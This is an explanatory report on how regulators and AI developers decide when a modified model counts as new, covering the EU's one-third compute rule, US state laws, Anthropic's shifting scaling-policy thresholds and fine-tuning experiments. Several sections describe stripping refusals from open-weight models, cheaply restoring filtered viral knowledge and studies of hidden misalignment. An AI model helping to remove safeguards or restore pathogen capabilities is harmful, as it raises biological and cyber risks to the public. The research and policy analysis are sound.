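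A developer can add untrained parameters to a trained model and then train the larger version. This saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the original model counts towards the total, so a developer can't restart the count by enlarging a model. But because of the saving, the total is still low relative to what the model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to about a fifth to be cautious.

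A developer can train a model with less compute and let it use more for each request, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶, without any change to its weights or legal status.

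Running a model with extra compute is expensive, which makes it a poor way to serve millions of customers. The expense would deter an attacker much less, since a few good answers might be enough. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to convert the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. But one user can run the same model with far more compute than another, so the developer may not know how much to add when it releases the weights.

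Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. Their corrections would also make the rule harder to use. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a regulator needs only one number, but with the corrections the regulator would also need to know which techniques a developer had used and how much compute each had saved.

### Rules in the United States

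California's legislature passed a different threshold for fine-tuning in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3×10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. A copy with less fine-tuning counted as a "covered model derivative".

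SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was a fixed amount of compute, so it would have given different results from the EU's, which is one-third of the original model's training compute. Using 4×10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model trained with 2×10²⁶ would have crossed California's threshold but not the EU's, because it is only 20% of the original compute. If another company used 5×10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model trained with 6×10²⁵, it would easily cross the EU's threshold. Under SB 1047, as Pistillo and Villalobos read it, that fine-tuning would apparently not have counted because the original model was too small, even though the total came to 1.1×10²⁶.

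An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have avoided some of these loopholes by including models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That would have tied the threshold to a fixed level of performance, but developers would no longer have known for certain whether the law covered them. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a key question in the debate was whether to base regulation on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

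California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This closes the gap in SB 1047 for developers that train a model in stages. The law applies to companies that have themselves used, or plan to use, that much compute, so it generally doesn't cover a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. A covered developer must publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but the law sets no numerical threshold for what counts as substantial.

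The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The US Commerce Department set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in a January 2025 rule restricting exports of closed models' weights, but announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

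### "Substantial modification" of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate test for changes to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or guides medical treatment. This test doesn't use a compute threshold. A system is the whole product, including the model. CERRE explains that a "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment, and if an outside company made the change, that company becomes the system's provider.

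In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge employees for promotion, gives it their attendance and performance records, and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, although the retailer may not have retrained the model. But a system that keeps learning after release may change a good deal without a new assessment, as long as the provider planned for those changes and assessed them at the start.

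This test can cover changes that a compute threshold misses. CERRE lists new tools, revised instructions and weaker filters, as well as fine-tuning, among the changes that may raise a system's risk. But the test needs an initial assessment for a specific purpose, and general-purpose systems usually lack one. It also gives providers a reason to define the initial assessment broadly, so that more of their later changes count as foreseen.

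CERRE wants the AI Office to publish examples of changes that do and do not qualify, and warns that an overly broad definition would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series of reports, and all three could benefit from a narrow definition. But CERRE also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, which would add to companies' work.

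There will be little experience with this test for some time, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq, they will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

### Combining compute with a check for new risks

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third rule and adding a second test for dangerous changes that take little compute. They consider it technically wrong to assume that fine-tuning on a small dataset is harmless, since even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly. They think full testing after every modification would be the most principled response, but many small companies could not carry it out.

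Their second test, a "consequence scan", draws on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A modifier would work out and record what could go wrong because of the change. It would become a provider if it exceeded the compute threshold or if the scan revealed a major new risk. Strong evidence that the risk had not materially changed could overturn that classification.

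| Modification | More than one-third of original compute? | Likely result of the scan | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | No | No major new risk | No |
| Fine-tuning on hate speech | No | Major new risk | Yes |
| Changing the weights to remove refusals | Usually not | Major new risk | Yes |
| Letting the model search an ordinary company archive | Not applicable | No major new risk | No |
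| Letting the model search a nuclear regulator's documents | Not applicable | Major new risk | Yes |

The last two rows involve no training, so this test covers more than modified weights. Hacker and Holweg would apply it sparingly in such cases. If a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated manual and a worker gets hurt, they think ordinary liability law should deal with the harm. They would make the company a model provider only if the consequences could be catastrophic. Under their proposal, any significant new risk that the Act covers would bring the basic duties, but only a change in systemic risk would bring the heavier ones.

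The scan lacks some of the certainty that makes compute thresholds attractive. "Major" has no numerical definition, and the modifier, who has an interest in finding nothing, makes the first judgement. Hacker and Holweg themselves advise firms to try to avoid provider status. A scan is also only a prediction. A company may notice that hate speech or virology papers are risky training data, but it is unlikely to foresee a change in behaviour that surprises researchers too, which only a test of the modified model could reveal.

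Liability would give companies some reason to take the scan seriously. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a new manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. The new manufacturer would not be liable for defects in parts of the product that the modification did not affect. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the original model and running the same tests on both versions to show which part caused the harm.

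## Case-by-case judgement in place of a fixed line

In Hacker and Holweg's scan, a modifier thinks through one particular change. A developer can treat every important decision about its models the same way. It explains in writing why it believes the risk is acceptable, instead of comparing a score with a cut-off, and outsiders review the argument. The best reason to do this is that nobody can yet say in advance which tests will show that a model has become too dangerous.

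Anthropic ran into this problem in biology. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that by early 2026 the company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

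Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a written argument. The part on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the second is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Under the third, the company argues that the specific processes it used to train these models were unlikely to have produced severe hidden misalignment.

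An argument in this form helps a reviewer judge a modification because the reviewer can check which claims still hold. Fine-tuning on a hospital's discharge letters would probably leave most of them intact. A new kind of reinforcement learning would require the reviewer to reassess the claim about training processes even if the model's test scores stayed the same, and a benchmark-relative threshold would miss that change.

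### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied each level of capability to an "AI Safety Level", a set of safeguards the company had to have in place before going further. It defined the early levels in detail but left the later ones mostly undefined. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

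Anthropic began to move away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It gave two reasons in its log of changes: tests chosen beforehand could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. It kept capability thresholds but split the response to them into two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second gives more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, mostly as a "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make about its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. It also dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's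 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the pledge as a binary trigger that the company replaced with more flexible responses.

Anthropic had other reasons besides ambiguous test results. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

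The company also argues that if one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, agree that this problem is real. They point out that the old policy, which started from strong future safeguards, already let Anthropic weaken them if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The rewrite therefore changed the starting point, so that Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

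Williams and Freund still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn more attention than a published report admitting high risk will. On balance, they came to prefer the new policy because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and thought it better for the company to admit this.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

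Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's justifications, which applies to any threshold a company enforces on itself. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This could have misled the public about the risk.

The incentive matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a company can then give either answer in good faith. Suppose the staff think a fine-tuned model is about as likely as not to have crossed a threshold. If saying that it has would delay the release by six months, they will face strong pressure to run one more test first. They have much less reason to put off saying so if the only consequence is having to publish an analysis.

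Anthropic's solution was to make it less burdensome to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, but the drawback is that a declaration now has fewer consequences. The alternative is to let somebody outside the company decide, and Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge which developers' arguments are adequate. For now, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already impose.

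### How the wording changed between April and July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. The table compares the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research in the April version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), with those in the July version, 3.4. A change "raises" the bar if a model must be more capable, or the evidence must be stronger, before Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed.

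| Element | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons: the model's contribution | Significant help | Replaces scarce experts across the whole project | Raises |
| Novel weapons: who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team | May lower slightly |
| Novel weapons: scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Lowers |
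| Novel weapons: what the team could do otherwise | Not specified | Assumes only the best AI of 2023 | Stops it rising as public models improve |
| Automated research: replacing all research staff | At no more than five times the cost | The same | None |
| Automated research: pace of progress | Double the rate expected without AI's help | Double that rate and double the fastest sustained rate seen without it | Raises |
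| Automated research: further acceleration | Could follow | Seems likely to follow | Raises |

The edits to the novel-weapons threshold, made in version 3.3 in May, narrowed it in one respect and widened it in another. A model that gives an expert team a great deal of help towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but cannot stand in for a leading specialist, would have crossed the April threshold but not the July one. The July threshold would instead cover a model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, which the April threshold did not. Anthropic's planned safeguards are the same in both versions, so the revision changed only when they apply.

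For automated research, every change made the threshold harder to reach. In the earlier example, a normal year brings a ninefold scale-up, and a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold one (9²). Suppose the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was fifteenfold a year. Version 3.1 would require 81-fold progress in a year and version 3.4 would require 225-fold (15²), so a year of 120-fold progress would meet the pace requirement in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4. A short burst of fast progress in the past cannot raise the requirement, because the comparison rate must have lasted for at least three generations of models.

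Anthropic says it made the July change after discussion of whether the threshold would count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. It decided that it would not. Whatever was slowing research might go on cancelling out the help from AI, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. The reasoning fits that aim, but a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and Anthropic warns in its own recommendations that AI systems at the threshold might be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments.

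Anthropic doesn't describe any of these edits as raising or lowering a threshold. It says version 3.3 revised the weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In its change log, it concedes that the threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Version 3.1 corrected an ambiguity in the February wording, which had referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first, which is harder to reach because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. On its website, Anthropic called the update minor and said it did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy document's log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

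### Correction or retreat

Even before this, critics had accused Anthropic of changing its rules as models caught up with them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from May 2025, cited a promise in the 2023 policy to define the fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Claude Opus 4 had just become the first model to trigger third-level protections, and the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests promised for the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

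The timing of events in 2026 is also awkward for Anthropic. On 10 February it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had met its threshold for entry-level research work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. It also removed the promise, noted by Williams and Freund, to make a positive case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic tightened the replacement on 8 July. In August it reported that its models had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before.

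METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the same question for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the change. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

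The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another, but credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. In a companion post, thezvi adds that a company that can change its policy at any time is really asking for trust.

Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a living document and that the revisions bring the wording closer to what it intended. Several facts support this. The company publishes its old versions and logs the changes. The weapons edits, some of which lower the threshold, do not look like an attempt to avoid crossing it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research, four months after making that threshold stricter.

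That declaration is the best evidence against the charge of evasion, but it also fits the argument about incentives, because it required little of Anthropic under the new policy. The company's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development work and more systematic checks on its models' behaviour. None of these plans includes a pause, and Anthropic had already launched the security research by April. The correction could be both sincere and convenient. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if the company reported its results under both the old and the new wording for a year after each change.

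The declaration shows how much room for judgement remains. It appeared in an amended prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

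The two statements are compatible, since the policy covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. Deciding early also makes sense, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But some of the policy's other rules, including the one that can require an outside review, apply to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. The company's finding is based on future models, and the policy does not make clear whether any current model qualifies.

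Anthropic did slow down soon afterwards, though the policy's plans for the threshold did not require it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the start of its next major training run by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Judgement can therefore produce more caution than the written rules require. But it also means that people outside the company could not have predicted the delay, and would have no grounds to object if the company did not slow down next time.

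### What outside reviewers can check

A written argument protects the public only if somebody independent can test it. METR has had several chances to do this, and it has not approved the arguments automatically. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. This finding does not mean that the risk is high, but it is useful because it shows that the reasoning was weak, which a pass mark on a test could not have revealed.

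Reviewers see only what the company shows them, and readers of their reports see less. Anthropic gave METR a large amount of internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the same reason will apply to almost any good evidence about automated research.

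The terms of a review matter too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a lighter review of Anthropic's August argument about misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Anthropic had the right to veto or redact. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviews that the policy requires have stronger terms. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions, and may publish criticism as long as it does not disclose confidential information. But the policy requires such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one.

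Even with good access, informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the threshold is a doubling, that range extends well below and well above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

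Anthropic also does not have to change its plans when a reviewer finds an argument inadequate, so any pressure to do so has to come from employees, customers, investors or the press. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report, thezvi complains that Anthropic more or less concedes an objection at several points but leaves its conclusion unchanged. A company that ignored a numerical threshold would at least have to explain why.

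### Government decisions without a published threshold

Governments can also decide case by case. In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a published threshold to show what had triggered the decision. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after changes to the model's safeguards. Those changes would have made no difference under a rule based purely on capability.

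Because of that flexibility, other developers cannot work out beforehand whether their own models, or modified versions of them, will face the same treatment. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether officials treat similar models alike. The export rule that the Commerce Department abandoned in 2025 was crude, but any company could compare its training compute with the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

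Review before release would make such decisions part of a regular process. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, but at least one leading developer was asking for something similar. Mathur reports that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would then run mandatory tests, and regulators could block a release or internal training if they judged the risk unacceptable.

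If a regulator reviewed every new frontier model, the company would no longer decide whether its own model had crossed the line, which would remove much of the incentive problem. But the regulator would still need a threshold for how much fine-tuning makes an old model new.

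## How much small modifications can change a model

The European Commission chose one-third of the original training compute as its threshold because it reasonably expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. But almost every modification uses less compute than that, so the rule works well only if smaller modifications rarely add much dangerous capability. Experiments since 2023 give little support to this assumption. In those experiments, the effect of a modification depended more on the training data and what the model could already do than on the amount of training.

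### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare the cost of improving a finished model with the benefit. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten on a test of general knowledge, so they converted every gain into training compute. Let *C* be the compute that went into the original model, and *C*′ the compute it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as well as the improved one. The compute-equivalent gain is

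*CEG* = *C*′ / *C*

Researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several tests it then outperformed GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training. By comparison, using one-third more compute for ordinary training produces a gain of only about 1.33.

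| What the training added | Share of original compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a web browser | About 0.01% | Over 13 on question answering |
| Use of several tools (Toolformer) | About 0.1% | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | About 0.31% | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests |
| Explanations from a larger model | About 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
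| Carefully cleaned scientific text | About 10% | About 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on mathematics |

Training a model on scientific text took about 1,000 times as large a share of compute as training one to browse the web, but it produced a smaller gain on science tests than browsing did on question answering. The InstructGPT result fits a compute threshold even less well, since a single round of training produced a very large gain on one kind of test and none on many others. Compute is still somewhat informative, because Davidson and colleagues found that the enhancements with the largest gains tended to use more of it, either in training or each time somebody used the model.

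They ran no experiments of their own and often had only enough data to calculate a minimum gain, so they put little confidence in any single estimate. None of the tests measured dangerous capability. The models tested were also much less refined than current ones, which developers teach to follow instructions and use tools before release. That training leaves downstream modifiers fewer easy improvements to make.

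### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much capability a determined attacker could add to the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played this role using OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

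The researchers trained the biology version with a web browser and on a mixture of public and private expert material. Its scores rose substantially on several tests. The largest rise was on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training examples for that skill.

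Wallace and colleagues also compared the modified gpt-oss with other models. A version of o3 that rarely refused beat it on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and trailed by one point on the other. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level. The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, by small margins. On most tests, another open-weight model performed about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training.

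Training for hacking had much less effect. The researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but its improvement on professional-level ones was within the margin of error. Without hints, the model completed none of the exercises that required working through a simulated network. Supervised fine-tuning and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts added no more than four percentage points.

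Removing refusals and letting the model browse the web had helped in biology but did not help with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, and extra practice at hacking did little to correct these weaknesses.

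OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that even the modified versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. This is good evidence that a skilled, well-funded modifier can fail to add much, but weaker evidence about the most anyone could add, because the modifications were limited. The training sets were small and included no real zero-days, the software around the model was simple, and nobody trained it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. A newer model with fewer general weaknesses might also gain more from the same hacking practice.

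The comparison with other open-weight models has a separate flaw, which biases it against OpenAI's model. The researchers did not give the other models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them.

### Restoring knowledge that developers left out

The documents OpenAI filtered out matter because a modification might achieve the most when it supplies something the model lacks. Biological models offer a way to test this. Evo 2 learned to predict DNA sequences from across all domains of life, and the Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes it as the largest fully open biological AI model at its release in February 2025. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data so that the model would not help anyone design a human pathogen.

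In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a genome language model on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and kept 12 more for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 181 viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next letter of a sequence. Because DNA has four letters, random guessing would give a perplexity of 4, and perfect prediction would give 1.

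They also tested whether each version could identify which mutations help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies. No version's training data included that virus. A score of 0.5 on this test is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Perplexity on 12 unseen human viruses | Predicting immune escape |
|---|---|---|
| Original Evo 2 | 3.83 | About chance |
| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | About chance |
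| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 3.55 | 0.59 |
| EVEscape, a specialised tool | – | 0.80 |

The modified model's perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the 110 viruses in its training data, but its predictions for unseen viruses were still close to guessing, and its advantage over the control on those viruses was not statistically significant. Its immune-escape score implies that it would rank a real escape mutation above another mutation about 59% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore restored a little of the model's ability to predict how an unfamiliar virus behaves, but a purpose-built tool was far better.

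Black and colleagues did not test whether the modified model could generate a working viral genome, a capability closer to what Evo 2's developers feared. They had also shortened the stretch of DNA the model could handle at once, which may have limited its performance. The control is useful for judging compute thresholds because it shows that further training on viruses was not enough to improve predictions of immune escape; only the copy trained on human viruses improved.

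Researchers also fine-tuned Evo 2 and examined its internal signals for *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, they found that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers despite data filtering. Someone can extract information from those layers by training a small separate program to interpret them. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a rule that applies only to modifications would not cover it.

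Fine-tuning Evo 2 has also become easier. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the fine-tuning in a weekend in March 2026 with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The work cost about $760, and the agent refused none of it. Perplexity on unseen viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, though the test used so few viruses that the drop could be due to chance (*P* = 0.10). Published code from another team made the job easier than it had been for Black and colleagues. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black think the risk of misuse is probably low even after fine-tuning, because other public models do better on some of the relevant tasks.

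Neither experiment could show how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) could make that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* because they trained their own protein models, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until the models matched the unfiltered ones at filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence and predicting how mutations affect a protein.

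The table shows the compute needed for full recovery at the three largest sizes. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP. The percentages use 6 × *P* × *D* to approximate the compute for the original training, which covered about 315 billion tokens at every size.

| Parameters | Recovering sequence prediction | Share of original compute | Recovering mutation prediction | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
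| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOP | 0.10–0.16% | Under 0.15 exaFLOP | Under 0.06% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOP | 0.33–0.37% | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOP | 0.05–0.10% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOP | 0.25–0.42% | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOP | 0.08–0.13% |

Even the most expensive recovery cost less than $80 in rented chip time. One-third of the largest model's original compute would be about 1,890 exaFLOP, nearly 80 times what full recovery took. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a budget of at least $1 million, enough to pay for this fine-tuning over 12,000 times, yet the hacking version of gpt-oss barely improved.

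A much lower compute threshold would catch such cases only if recovery took a predictable share of the original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share needed for sequence prediction grew with model size, but earlier researchers found the opposite in a family of language models based on GPT-2. A threshold of 0.1% would have caught the recovery of sequence prediction in the table but could have missed mutation prediction at all three sizes. It would also cover many harmless modifications.

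These results have a narrow scope. Maiwald and colleagues restored an ability that they had deliberately removed, in models far smaller than a frontier chatbot, and they already had the missing data. Filtering had also removed fairly little, and most of the loss in the largest model concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The experiment shows that training with 0.4% of the original compute can completely restore a specific ability, but it does not show that this much training could make any model dangerous.

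The one-third rule would not apply to these models because even the largest took roughly 5.7×10²¹ FLOP to train, well below the Commission's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. A specialised model trained with more compute might not fall under the rule either. One example the Commission gives is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to simulate weather or physical systems, which is out of scope because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

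If the data matter more than the compute, a rule could depend on what data a modifier used for training. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost $50,000 today. The public database it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to create. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels and leaving the vast majority unrestricted. The top level would cover data that could teach a model what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains.

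Bloomfield and colleagues designed the levels to control access to new data, but a regulator could also use them to require anyone who fine-tunes a model on data from the top levels to test it, however little compute they use. Data that are already public would still be easy to obtain, though. The levels also assume that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only from data closely related to it, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise their scheme if models can infer the same information from ordinary sequences.

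### Gains that nobody trained for

Hacking is a dangerous ability that can develop without specialised data. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking abilities. They attributed these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which helped the model both repair security flaws and exploit them.

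Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack worried them most.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index that mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

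They were less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

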